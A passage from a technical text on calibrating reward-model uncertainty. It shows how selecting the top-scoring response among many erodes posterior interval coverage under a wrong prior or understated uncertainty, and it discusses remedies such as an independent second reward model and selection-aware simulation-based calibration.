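The posterior protects against selection only if the prior is right, because the prior determines how far high estimates are pulled down. The interval x ± 1.96 is itself the exact posterior interval under a flat prior. Suppose the developer instead uses a normal prior with standard deviation 3, when the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Nominal 95% intervals then have 96% coverage for a random response, so the mistake looks harmless, but coverage is only 72% for the best of 100. Weight decay that is too weak could cause the same problem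 for reward heads.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the same difficulty in online experiments at Meta, where people use the same data to choose a treatment and estimate its effect. They warn that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the prior under selection.

Selection also favours responses whose uncertainty the model understates. Suppose that 10 of the 100 responses are unusual and have estimation errors with a standard deviation of 3, while the posterior gives every response a standard deviation of 1. Coverage for a random response is still about 92%. But an unusual response is selected about three-quarters of the time, and coverage for the selected response is only about 41%. Widening every interval by 17% restores average coverage to 95%, but coverage for the selected response rises only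 to about 47%. A width factor learned from random held-out pairs is therefore a poor correction for responses that the reward model selects.

One safeguard is to estimate the chosen response's reward with a second reward model, fitted to different comparisons. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, they did not influence the choice, so its intervals have their ordinary coverage. But two models that share a pretrained network may overrate the same responses.

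A tester can also include the selection in SBC without extra refits. In each simulation, the refitted model scores a fixed set of 100 responses to one prompt, and the tester ranks the true contrast between the winner and a fixed reference response among draws from the posterior. For an exact posterior, the ranks are still uniform because the selection depends only on the simulated labels. Like any form of SBC, this check assumes that the prior is right. Drawing the true rewards from a second plausible prior, while leaving the refits unchanged, would show how much the winner's coverage depends on the choice of prior.
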